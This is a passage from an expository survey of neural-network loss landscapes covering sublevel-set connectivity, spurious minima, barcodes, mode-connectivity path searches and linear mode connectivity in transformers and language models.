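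The penalty matters here because it limits the size of the output weights. If the two output weights were 1,000 and −999, merging the neurons could change the output by about 100.

A wide network must contain neurons that point in nearly the same direction, because the range of possible directions is limited. With two inputs, the directions form a circle. To free four neurons out of 100, we divide the circle into 24 arcs of 15 degrees. Some arc must contain at least five neurons, and merging them into one frees four. With 1,000 neurons we can use 249 arcs of about 1.4 degrees, so the neurons we merge lie within an arc about a tenth as wide.

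The directions of n-dimensional vectors form a sphere of dimension n − 1. If we divide this sphere into a number of patches proportional to m, the diameter of a patch shrinks only like m^(−1/(n−1)), which is slower when there are more inputs.

Freeman and Bruna use this argument to state that the excess over λ is O(m^(−1/n)). Their exponent is 1/n because their simple bound on the number of patches treats the sphere as n-dimensional. The rate follows from the argument if some small network of fixed size has a loss below λ, since the number of neurons to free then stays constant as the width grows. When λ is close to the lowest possible loss, the small network has to grow with m. The proof then shows that the excess tends to zero but gives no rate, because it doesn't estimate how quickly e(l) approaches its limit.

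If the excess tends to zero as the width grows, any two points in a sublevel set of a wide enough network can be joined by a path that rises only slightly above its level. The sublevel sets may still be disconnected at every finite width.

### Cross-entropy and rates near the optimum

Baturin extends the argument to every loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the network's output, meaning that a change in the output changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This includes two-class cross-entropy, whose slope always lies between −1 and 1, but not squared error, whose slope grows without limit. The limit on the input weights and the penalty on the output weights are the same as before. The results concern all pairs of points in a sublevel set, including points that training would never reach.

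The proof first scales every active neuron's input weight vector up to length 1 and its output weight down to match, which preserves the network's output without increasing the penalty. After that, only the directions of the input weights matter, and a more careful count of patches gives an excess of O(m^(−1/(n−1))) at any fixed level above the limit of e(l). The two halves of the path might reach the same small network with its neurons in different orders. The proof handles this by using an idle neuron as a buffer while the others exchange roles, as in the three-neuron example.

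For levels near the optimum, the proof needs a bound on how well a small network can approximate a large one. Baturin picks l neurons of the large network at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their output weights, and gives them all output weights of equal size with the original signs. The resulting small network equals the large one on average, and its typical error falls like 1/√l, so e(l) is within O(l^(−1/2)) of its limit.

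Enlarging the small network lowers its loss, but making room for it requires merging more neurons that are further apart. These effects balance when l is about m^(2/(n+1)), and the excess is then O(m^(−1/(n+1))).

With a single input and no biases, a neuron's input weight has only two possible directions, positive and negative. Merging neurons therefore reduces any network to at most two active ones without raising the loss. At width 4 or more, at least two neurons are then free to form the best two-neuron network, so every sublevel set is exactly connected. Four may not be the smallest width that guarantees this, since three neurons were enough in the worked example with two samples, where the loss had no penalty.

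### What the exponents mean

These rates become very slow as the number of inputs grows. The table gives the factor by which the width must increase to halve each bound.

| Inputs | Freeman and Bruna, m^(−1/n) | Baturin at a fixed level, m^(−1/(n−1)) | Baturin near the optimum, m^(−1/(n+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 784 | 10²³⁶ | 5 × 10²³⁵ | 2 × 10²³⁶ |

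The rate near the optimum is slow because the reference network in the proof is small. With 10 inputs, a network of 2,048 neurons allows a reference network of only about four neurons. A network of 4.2 million neurons allows about 16, which halves the error of 1/√l, where l is the number of neurons in the reference network.

These bounds are not useful in practice for images with 784 pixels. When the loss has no penalty, 60,001 neurons are enough for connected sublevel sets on a training set of 60,000 images, and no feasible increase in width beyond that would halve the bounds.

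But these are upper bounds for the worst case, in which the neurons spread out as evenly as possible over all directions. Baturin notes that the bound is pessimistic if the active neurons occupy a set of lower dimension. Neither proof shows that barriers of this size exist.

### Gaps measured on small networks

Baturin also measured the excess on small problems with one, two or four inputs. Each data set had 384 points and the networks had 8 to 128 neurons, so every network was narrower than the training set. The loss was the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Baturin trained eight networks for each data set and width, then searched for paths between pairs of them.

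The experiment searched for each path in two ways. One followed the construction in the proof. The other, introduced by Freeman and Bruna, started from a straight line, used training to lower the loss at its high points, and repeated this on the shorter segments. The experiment evaluated the loss at points along each path and used a bound on its slope to cover the gaps between them. This certified the highest loss on the whole path, up to rounding errors.

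Of the 900 pairs recorded, 720 had width 16 or more. For each of these, the better of the two paths rose at most 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ above the chosen level, or 0.14% of that level. Straight lines between the same pairs rose much higher, with a median of 0.048. At width 8, some pairs with two or four inputs had large gaps even on the better path.

These results do not test the predicted exponents. The search stopped refining once a path came within 10⁻⁵ of the level, so the gaps cannot shrink much further with width. The penalty had also switched off at least four neurons in every trained network of width 32 or more, so the proof's construction had nothing to merge. In a separate test, Baturin split neurons until all of them were active and then merged some again. The loss never increased by more than 4% of the theoretical limit for that merger.

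A rerun with cross-entropy gave less favourable results. With the same loss level for all widths, the largest gap at width 16 or more was 0.0071, about 5% of the level. At levels close to the best loss found for each width, the largest gap was 0.10, or 80% of the level. These large values may reflect the limits of the search, which can miss low paths that exist.

### A downhill path from a random start

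The bounds so far cover even the worst pair of points. Venturi and colleagues instead consider a typical starting point. In their Theorem 15, each neuron's input weights and bias start at a random point on the unit sphere, and the output weights can start anywhere. The activation is the ReLU or another function that scales in proportion to its input, and the loss is squared error without a penalty.

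With probability at least 1 − δ, there is a path along which the loss never rises, ending within λ of the lowest loss that any function of the inputs could achieve. The required width is O((1/λ) log(1/(λδ))). With δ = 0.01, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.005 multiplies the width by about 2.15, whatever the number of inputs. If the target is sufficiently regular, the gap between the loss at the end of the path and the lowest achievable loss is close to 1/m at width m.

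The path moves only the output weights, in a straight line. With enough random neurons, suitable output weights can approximate the target well, and finding those weights is a convex problem. Gradient descent on the output weights alone solves it, so in this case the path exists and training also succeeds. Venturi and colleagues acknowledge that this way of training usually performs worse than training both layers, which may need fewer neurons for the same loss.

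Although n does not appear in the rate, the constant hidden in the O must depend on the target, because no fixed number of random neurons can fit every target, however jagged, to the same accuracy. This constant can be very large when the network has many inputs.

The theorem also does not exclude valleys. From a random start, the network can get within λ of the lowest loss without the loss ever increasing, but there may be valleys below that level. The theorem implies that, for fixed data, the chance of landing in a valley whose floor is much higher than the lowest loss falls as the width grows.

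### Students with a few extra neurons

Safran and Shamir's experiments with Gaussian inputs show how much a few extra neurons can help. A student network learns to copy a teacher network with orthogonal weight vectors. All output weights are fixed at 1, and only the input weights are trained.

The table gives the percentage of gradient descent runs that ended in a poor local minimum, out of 1,000 random starts for each combination of teacher and student with up to 20 neurons.

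| Teacher neurons | Student of the same size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

When the teacher had five or fewer neurons, every run reached a perfect fit. Giving the student one extra neuron helped a great deal for small teachers but less for large ones. No student with two or more extra neurons got stuck, though Safran and Shamir caution that poor minima might still exist for such students at larger sizes.

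These minima are poor only compared with the perfect fit that exists. When both networks had 20 neurons, the average loss where training got stuck was 0.033. This is about 99% lower than the loss of the best constant prediction on the same task, which is about 3.4.

In the smallest example, the student and teacher networks each have six neurons. Five of the student's neurons almost match five of the teacher's, but each is also tilted slightly towards the teacher's sixth neuron. The student's sixth neuron points mostly away from the teacher's sixth. To fit the teacher perfectly, it would have to reverse direction, but every small step towards that raises the loss.

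To prove that these points are close to true minima, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero. They then used exact arithmetic to check that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Together with a bound on how fast the curvature can change, these results imply that the loss on a small sphere around the point is higher than at its centre, so a local minimum lies inside the sphere. The minimum is strict, which is possible because the fixed output weights rule out rescaling.

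A strict poor minimum of this kind has positive depth. Making the output weights trainable would not remove the barrier. While they stay positive, the network computes the same functions as before, because each output weight can be absorbed into its neuron's input weights. Before any output weight could reach zero, the path would have to cross the small sphere, where the loss is higher. The experiments do not measure how deep the minima are.

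### How a minimum turns into a saddle

Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain why one or two neurons make such a difference. They study the same problem with n inputs and n teacher neurons, and use its symmetry. If we rotate the inputs so that each teacher neuron responds to just one, then renumbering the inputs and the student's neurons in the same way leaves the loss unchanged. The poor minima tend to be symmetric too, so Arjevani and Field can describe the weights at each one with a few numbers and calculate the curvature of the loss there for large n.

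At the most symmetric poor minimum, any such renumbering leaves the student's weights unchanged. One extra neuron turns this minimum into a saddle with n − 1 independent directions of descent. The downward curvature is about −0.0075 for large n, while the smallest upward curvature is about 0.09. Near the saddle, gradient flow therefore takes about 133 units of time to increase its distance from the saddle along a descent direction by a factor of e (about 2.7). This is over 1,300 steps at the step size of 0.1 that Safran and Shamir used.

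This minimum matters little in practice, because gradient descent from the usual random starts does not find it. The minima that training does find, including the six-neuron example, are slightly less symmetric, with one teacher neuron that the student fails to match. They need two extra neurons:

- With no extra neuron, the smallest curvature at such a point is about 0.09 for large n, so it is a minimum.
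- With one extra neuron, the smallest curvature is only about 0.004, so it is still a minimum but barely.
- With two extra neurons, the smallest curvature is −0.12 or lower, so it is a saddle with at least n − 2 directions of descent.

The loss at these points changes much less than the curvature. To leading order, the first extra neuron lowers the loss by about 10% and the second by a further 0.02%. The extra neurons help mainly by creating a path along which the loss can decrease.

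The calculation also suggests why training with one extra neuron often succeeds even though the minimum still exists. As the curvature approaches zero, many saddles move closer to the minimum, and the region from which gradient descent flows into it shrinks. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the smallest curvature at the points where training got stuck was also lower with an extra neuron. With an 18-neuron teacher, it averaged 0.039 when the student was the same size and 0.0064 when the student had one more neuron.

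Arjevani and Field do not show that two extra neurons are always enough. As n grows, less symmetric minima appear, and these may survive the addition of two neurons. Their results still hold if the teacher's weights change slightly, so they do not depend on perfect symmetry.

### Counting parameters instead of neurons

A student network needs few extra neurons because its teacher fits the data perfectly at a small width. Random labels have no such structure, so the number of samples matters again. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compare the number of samples with the number of parameters, which in a fully connected network is much larger than the number of neurons.

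Some researchers borrow an idea from the physics of granular materials. Grains in a box can move freely at low density, but at a critical density they jam and can no longer avoid pressing on one another. In the analogy, the positions of the grains correspond to the network's parameters, the requirement that two grains must not overlap corresponds to the constraint set by a training sample, and the density corresponds to the number of samples per parameter.

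The loss is a two-class version of the hinge loss. A sample contributes nothing if the network classifies it correctly by a margin of at least ½. Otherwise it contributes ½Δ², where Δ is the shortfall, and counts as unsatisfied even if the network classifies it correctly.

Their argument about poor minima counts directions. Let D be the number of parameters and U the number of unsatisfied samples. The curvature of the loss is the sum of two terms:

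- One comes from the slopes of the shortfalls. It is never negative, and it is zero in at least D − U independent directions.
- The other comes from the curvature of the shortfalls and can have either sign. For ReLU networks on random data, it is negative on a set of directions of dimension D/2.

If U is less than D/2, the dimensions D − U and D/2 add up to more than D, so the two sets share a direction. The loss curves downwards in that direction, so the point is not a minimum. A poor minimum therefore needs at least D/2 unsatisfied samples, which is impossible if D is more than 2N.

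ReLU networks need a correction because their loss has kinks, which can make a point stable even where the curvature is negative. Geiger and colleagues found kinks in 21% to 25% of directions. That leaves at least a quarter of the directions, so a poor minimum needs at least D/4 unsatisfied samples. Networks with more than four parameters per sample should therefore have no poor minima.

This condition is far weaker than requiring a width of N. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, a two-layer network with one output needs only about 306 neurons to have four parameters per sample. The argument relies on every parameter continuing to affect the output and on the fraction of negative directions, which Geiger and colleagues derive for random data and check numerically, so it is not a theorem that holds for all data.

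In their experiments, the transition occurred at about 0.35 parameters per sample, well inside the limit of four. They trained networks with about 8,000 parameters and two, three or five hidden layers on random points with random labels. Training fitted all the samples when there were fewer than 2.8 samples per parameter and failed when there were more than 2.9. For a given number of parameters, depth made no difference.

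The number of unsatisfied samples per parameter jumped from zero to about 0.75 at the transition. This fits the argument, which implies that a network cannot get stuck with only a few unsatisfied samples.

Geiger and colleagues trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, after reducing each image to ten numbers. The networks needed fewer parameters for these images than for random data, and the gap seemed to widen as the number of images grew. The number of parameters needed might therefore grow more slowly than the number of images, or even level off.

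The position of the transition also depended slightly on the training method. If networks just below the critical size were reaching their lowest possible loss, the method should not matter. Geiger and colleagues take the difference as a sign that these networks get stuck in local minima.

Poor minima can still exist above the transition if many parameters have no effect on the output. The relevant count is the effective number of parameters, which is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the network's outputs near the training samples. In the example with samples at x = 1 and x = −1, when every neuron is right-hand, changing the weights only changes the slope of the network for positive inputs. The effective number of parameters is then one, and the plateau at loss 2 exists, at every width.

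## Barriers measured in trained networks

The theorems so far cover whole families of networks, and their bounds are often too loose to be informative about a particular network. Researchers can instead try to measure that network's barriers. If it has around ten parameters, they can sample the loss landscape and estimate the depth of every minimum, but with millions of parameters they can only search for low-loss paths between solutions that training has already found.

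### A ceiling on every pass

Some barriers are low because two solutions can be connected through a network that outputs zero for every input. Suppose A and B are solutions of a network whose last layer is linear and whose loss is convex in the outputs. We move A's last-layer weights and biases to zero in a straight line, change all the other parameters to B's, and then move the last layer to B's values in a straight line. The loss is constant in the middle stage because the network outputs zero whatever its other parameters are. In the other two stages, the loss is convex along the line, so it never exceeds its value at the higher end. The highest loss on the path is therefore at most the largest of L(A), L(B) and L₀, where L₀ is the loss of the zero-output network.

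For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, L₀ is the loss of random guessing, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 with ten classes and ln 100 ≈ 4.61 with 100. In the earlier one-neuron example, L₀ is 2.5, the same as the height of the pass between the two valleys. A measured pass is informative only if it lies well below L₀.

### Every minimum of a very small network

Barannikov and colleagues draw each local minimum as a line segment from the level where its component of the sublevel set appears to the level where it merges with a lower one, so the length of the segment is the depth. They call the set of segments a barcode. Their algorithm estimates the barcode in three steps:

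1. Draw many random points from a box in parameter space and calculate the loss at each.
2. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, leaving out links longer than a set distance.
3. Add the points one at a time in order of increasing loss, and keep track of the clusters that the linked points form.

A point with no links to earlier points starts a new cluster and marks a local minimum. A point linked to a single cluster joins it. A point linked to several clusters merges them and marks a pass. The cluster with the lowest minimum absorbs the others, and for each absorbed cluster the algorithm records its lowest loss and the loss at the merger.

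Seven evenly spaced points are enough to illustrate this on the tilted double well f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, with each point linked to the points next to it:

| Point added | f(x) | Neighbours already present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.30 | none | cluster A starts |
| 1 | 0.30 | none | cluster B starts |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | −1 | joins A |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | joins B |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.5 and 0.5 | A absorbs B |
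| −1.5 | 1.11 | −1 | joins A |
| 1.5 | 2.01 | 1 | joins A |

The algorithm records cluster B's birth at 0.30 and its merger at 1.00, which gives a depth of 0.70. The exact depth is 0.72.

The error depends on how closely the points fill the box. If every location is within ε of a sampled point, the recorded levels are off by less than ε times the steepest slope of the loss. Halving the spacing takes 2ᴰ times as many points for a network with D parameters, or 128 times as many for 7 parameters and 32,768 for 15. Barannikov and colleagues tested the algorithm in up to 15 dimensions and with up to 100 million points. In a 15-dimensional box, 100 million points are about as dense as a grid with 3.4 points along each side, so estimates for the larger networks must be rough.

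They applied the method to seven fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers of two or three neurons. Each network had to fit a sum of four sine and cosine waves at 101 evenly spaced inputs, and the loss was the mean squared error plus a penalty on the weights. They give the merger levels for three of the networks. The last column compares these levels with L₀, which is about 0.73 for this target.

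| Neurons in each hidden layer | Levels at which minima merge | Share of L₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 75% to 89% |
| 2, 2 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 48% to 62% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 14% to 41% |

Barannikov and colleagues stress that the highest loss in the box was around 200 or more, so all the minima and their passes lie in a tiny part of the range, near the bottom. They conclude that gradient descent cannot get stuck at a high local minimum. But the ceiling argument already implies that the passes lie below about 0.73, apart from a small allowance for the penalty. The passes of the two-neuron network are high compared with 0.73, and the barcode doesn't rule out minima with a loss only slightly lower than that of a network that always outputs zero.

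The decline from the first row to the last is more informative, since L₀ is the same for all three networks. But each extra layer also adds parameters, so the decline could be due to depth, size, or both.

Sampling the whole space is infeasible for large networks, so Barannikov and colleagues propose drawing a path from a known minimum to a lower point and lowering it by gradient descent, using only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path. The group's follow-up, *Topological obstructions in neural networks learning* (2020), extends the work to convolutional and ResNet-like networks on image data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and again finds that barcodes move lower as networks get deeper and wider.

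### What a path between two solutions proves

Most experiments on large networks train the same architecture twice from different random starts and then search for a path between the two solutions. Any path found gives an upper bound on the barrier, because a lower path may exist. The measured bound could be too low, however, if the loss spikes between the points where the researchers evaluated it.

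Freeman and Bruna point out that a search can fail to find a low-loss path between two networks even when one exists, because it may have needed more time or a different route. They think repeated failures suggest that no such path exists, but say that numerical experiments cannot in general prove this.

A low barrier between two good solutions also doesn't show that poor minima are shallow. In the worked example with two samples, the one-neuron network has a poor minimum of depth 0.5 but no barrier between its global minima, while the two-neuron network has a barrier between its global minima but no poor minimum of positive depth.

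If solution A has a slightly higher loss than solution B, the measured barrier between them is an upper bound on the depth of A. Low barriers therefore show that the minima training finds are shallow, but they don't measure the depth of worse minima that training happened to avoid. Measuring that would require starting from a point where training got stuck, or timing how long noisy training takes to escape from it.

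### Building a chain of networks

Freeman and Bruna's path search, mentioned earlier, is called Dynamic String Sampling (2016). For a chosen loss level c, it works as follows:

1. Train two networks from different random starts until both have loss below c.
2. Evaluate the loss along the straight line between them. If it never exceeds c, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the network at the midpoint of the line, or at its highest point, and train it until its loss is below c.
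4. Repeat from step 2 for each of the two shorter lines.

The result is a chain of networks in which every straight segment stays below c. Training the intermediate networks to slightly below c makes success more likely. At worst, the number of networks doubles with each round of subdivision, but in practice it levelled off and then fell, at least when c was not too low.

This experiment tests whether a barrier exists at a given level instead of measuring its height. To describe the landscape further, Freeman and Bruna count the intermediate networks and divide the length of the path by the distance between its endpoints. The ratio is 1 if a straight line is enough, as it always is for a convex loss.

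The experiments covered small sigmoid networks fitting polynomials, convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank corpus. The paths between trained networks were nearly straight at high loss, but they became longer and needed more intermediate networks as the loss limit fell. On MNIST, the paths stayed short relative to the straight-line distance between their endpoints, even for networks close to the best accuracy then known. On CIFAR-10, the paths were much more curved even at a modest 80% test accuracy.

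The losses come from a restricted test set, so strictly speaking the paths lie in sublevel sets of the test loss, not the training loss. Both networks were also trained only to a loss of c, so the results do not show that the lowest sublevel sets are connected.

Freeman and Bruna's path search failed on a problem they designed to have disconnected solutions. A network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs had to map three points in the plane to one another in a cycle. They tried to connect one solution to a copy with two of its hidden neurons swapped, but the path kept a stretch of high error however long the search ran. They argue that the task needs all 12 of the network's parameters. However, three samples with two outputs each impose only six equations, so the perfect solutions should form continuous families. The parameter count alone does not prove that the two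 solutions are disconnected.

### Elastic bands between image classifiers

Draxler and colleagues (2018) measured the heights of passes in larger image classifiers, with a method that chemists use to find the energy needed for a molecule to change shape. It starts with a row of networks, called pivots, spaced along the straight line between two solutions. At each step, every pivot moves downhill, but only perpendicular to the path. Otherwise, the pivots near a pass would slide towards the two ends and leave the highest part of the path unsampled. After each step, the method spaces the pivots evenly again.

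The search also evaluates the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots and inserts another pivot where the loss rises too far above the value expected from those two. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 rounds with a total of 16,000 steps for each pair of minima, which took about as much computation as training the network once. For one ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections, the first four rounds cut the highest loss on the path to about a fifth of its starting value.

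A search of this kind can settle on a path whose maximum loss is higher than necessary. Draxler and colleagues reduced this risk by working with ten solutions for each architecture. Joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C, whose maximum loss is the higher of the two paths' maxima. Nine paths that link all ten solutions therefore give upper bounds on the barriers for all 45 pairs. The algorithm repeatedly removes the path with the highest maximum loss, which splits the solutions into two groups, and searches for a better path between them.

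The table shows the average training loss at the solutions and at the passes for some of the architectures. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The first three networks are plain convolutional networks, listed with the number of channels in each convolutional layer. DenseNets connect each layer directly to many later ones.

| Network | CIFAR-10: solutions | Passes | Rise | CIFAR-100: solutions | Passes | Rise |
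|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 | 1.617 | 1.903 | 0.286 |
| 1 layer, 96 channels | 0.332 | 0.390 | 0.058 | 1.055 | 1.330 | 0.276 |
| 3 layers, 48 channels | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.025 | 0.439 | 0.612 | 0.173 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.191 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 0.255 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.0038 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
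| DenseNet-100-12-BC | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.0021 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

These passes are far below the ceiling. For the larger DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the pass is at about 0.1% of L₀. This network's training loss fell below that level only at epoch 205 of 266, where an epoch is one run through the training images.

Draxler and colleagues report that passes get lower as networks become deeper and wider. In most of their comparisons the level of the pass does fall, but the barrier (the rise in the table) changes less regularly. On CIFAR-100, making the one-layer network eight times as wide hardly changed the rise, and the rise was larger for ResNet-56 than for ResNet-20. In these cases the passes were lower mainly because the solutions themselves were lower. ResNet-56 had higher passes than ResNet-44 on both data sets, although the search may simply have found worse paths for it.

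The ten solutions were distinct networks. For the ResNets and DenseNets, at most 70% of the test images that one solution misclassified were also misclassified by another. On these architectures, the test error rose along the paths by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

Draxler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Andrew Ballard and colleagues that used the same kind of search on a network with one hidden layer. That study found high barriers when the layer had three neurons, but these disappeared with more neurons.

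### Curves with a single bend

In the same year, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, independently found low paths with a much simpler shape. They keep the two solutions A and B fixed and train one extra network C that determines the curve between them. The simplest curve goes straight from A to C and then straight from C to B. Another is the smooth quadratic curve

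φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B,  with t running from 0 to 1.

At each training step, a random t is picked and C is updated using the gradient of the loss at the point φ(t) on the curve. This lowers the average loss along the curve but does not directly minimise the highest loss, so a curve with a lower peak may exist even after C has converged.

For image classifiers of the VGG and ResNet families, a path with a single well-chosen bend was enough to join independently trained solutions with almost constant loss. A straight line between two such solutions usually crosses a region of high loss.

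The low-loss region also extends beyond thin paths. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional shapes of low loss, built from triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, that connect many independently trained networks. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that when networks share the early part of their training and separate late enough, the average of their weights performs better than the individual networks. These networks also differ in as many independent directions as the number of networks allows, even with about 300 networks.

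### Networks that can lose half their neurons

The theorems that require a layer as wide as the training set don't explain these results, since the networks in the experiments are much narrower. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, propose an explanation based on a property of the trained solutions. They call a solution ε-dropout stable if it still works with half its neurons. More precisely, one must be able to switch off at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer, or in the last two, and so on down to all hidden layers, and rescale the outputs of the rest, so that the loss rises by at most ε. (Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step.)

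They prove that any two ε-dropout stable solutions A and B of a ReLU network have a barrier of at most ε. The loss must be convex in the outputs, but there is no condition on the number of training samples. For a network with one hidden layer, the path has these steps:

1. Move A's output weights in a straight line to the values for its thinned version, which leaves half the neurons idle.
2. Give the idle neurons the input weights of the neurons that B's thinned version uses. The loss does not change.
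3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's thinned version to B's.
4. Use the neurons that are now idle to put B's neurons in the right order, again at constant loss, and then restore B's full set of output weights.

The loss is convex in the output weights, so only the thinning can raise it above the higher endpoint, and by at most ε. The construction resembles Freeman and Bruna's proof for penalised two-layer networks, but Freeman and Bruna use the width to prove that there is room for a second network, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues assume there is room and test this in experiments.

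With more hidden layers, changing a lower layer's weights in a straight line could raise the loss. The path avoids this by changing lower weights only while they don't affect the output. It first makes half of the neurons in the last hidden layer idle. It then builds a thinner copy of the network in the idle neurons and moves the output weights over to this copy. The original neurons are now idle, so the path can alter them before moving the output weights back. Repeating this thins the network one layer at a time.

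Kuditipudi and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on MNIST without dropout tended to be fairly dropout-stable. The networks had three layers of 32 filters, and the researchers sampled 20 thinned versions at each size and kept the best. They also found that networks only a few filters wide reach low loss on MNIST. The barrier is lower if the path needs to free only enough filters to hold such a small network.

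In one experiment, a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout applied to whole filters classified 95% of the training images correctly with dropout on and 99% with it off. A constructed path between two such networks kept the loss fairly low. On the straight line between them, the loss rose to 2.34, slightly above the ceiling of 2.30 that the path through zero outputs guarantees, and the accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

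This explanation covers only the solutions that training finds. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU student of any width has disconnected global minima on some data set generated by a teacher network with only two hidden neurons. Since a width of N + 1 is enough to connect the sublevel sets for N samples, such a data set must have at least as many samples as the student has neurons. By their own theorem, at least one of the disconnected minima must rely on more than half of its neurons.

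Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that training with squared error by SGD that uses each sample only once leads to solutions that become more dropout stable as the number of neurons m grows. They also prove that two such solutions are connected by a path of straight segments on which the loss exceeds that of the endpoints by at most a term proportional to √(log m / m). Going from 1,000 to about 4,900 neurons halves this term, whatever the number of inputs. Halving the worst-case bounds for two-layer networks with 784 inputs required about 10²³⁶ times as many neurons. Much of the difference comes from considering only the points that SGD reaches.

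Researchers still disagree about whether dropout stability fully explains mode connectivity. Yunis argues that the common theoretical explanations do not account for it, and instead studies how the singular values and vectors of the weight matrices change during training.

### Transformers and language models

Tian and colleagues (2025) developed a path-finding method that extended the search for curved low-loss paths to transformers. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies this method to transformers trained to add numbers modulo 97. On the paths between independently trained models, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%. Ten repetitions gave similar results, which led to the conjecture that the region with loss up to 0.0015 is connected. The repetitions support this conjecture for models that training finds, but they would not reveal a component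 that training never reaches. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence of curved low-loss paths for generative models and for contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched pairs.

Most work on language models measures loss along straight lines instead, because averaging the weights of two models is useful only if the loss stays low on the line between them. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier, which it credits to Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, as the highest loss on the straight line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. Other papers subtract the value interpolated between the endpoints' losses. Under either definition, the straight-line barrier is at least as large as the barrier over all paths.

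Loss usually rises to a high value somewhere along the straight line between two independently trained models. It often stays low along the line between models that continued training from a shared checkpoint. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and says that training from random initializations explores disconnected regions. Experiments with bent paths suggest that these regions are connected, though not by straight lines.

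Researchers align independently trained networks before interpolating between them. Reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the function a network computes. In a transformer, neither does reordering the attention heads, or rotating the vectors passed between layers if every layer compensates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus et al., 2025) uses such transformations to bring one model closer to the other. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) also matches the experts of the two models, and finds straight low-loss paths between the models across a wide range of configurations.

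Alignment changes what the experiment measures, because the line now ends at a transformed copy of B that computes the same function but lies elsewhere in parameter space. In the two-neuron example, alignment turns one mirror-image solution into the other, so the aligned barrier is zero, although the loss must rise by 0.5 along any path between the original points. This difference matters mainly when alignment reorders neurons, because swapping two neurons without raising the loss generally requires spare capacity, while a rotation can be applied gradually at constant loss.

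Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, measured how much a bend in the path lowers the barrier after alignment. They trained GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters on roughly 983 million tokens each, using either AdamW or Muon. The table gives the average barrier in validation loss between models trained with the same optimiser, along a straight line and along Garipov and colleagues' path with one bend.

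| Training text | AdamW, straight | AdamW, one bend | Muon, straight | Muon, one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A rise of 0.4 in the loss multiplies the perplexity by about 1.5, and a rise of 0.05 by about 1.05. Bending the path therefore removes most of the barrier. The rest could be a real barrier or a limit of the search, since a path with more bends might be lower.

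Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, reduced the barrier along the straight line between two models. Their method first sets the order of neurons and heads by comparing weights. It then uses the loss along the line to choose rotations and other continuous transformations for both models, whereas earlier methods transform only one. For language models with 160 million parameters, the barrier on WikiText fell to nearly zero, and for models with billions of parameters it was small. For ViT-L, a large image classifier, ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69% along the whole line.

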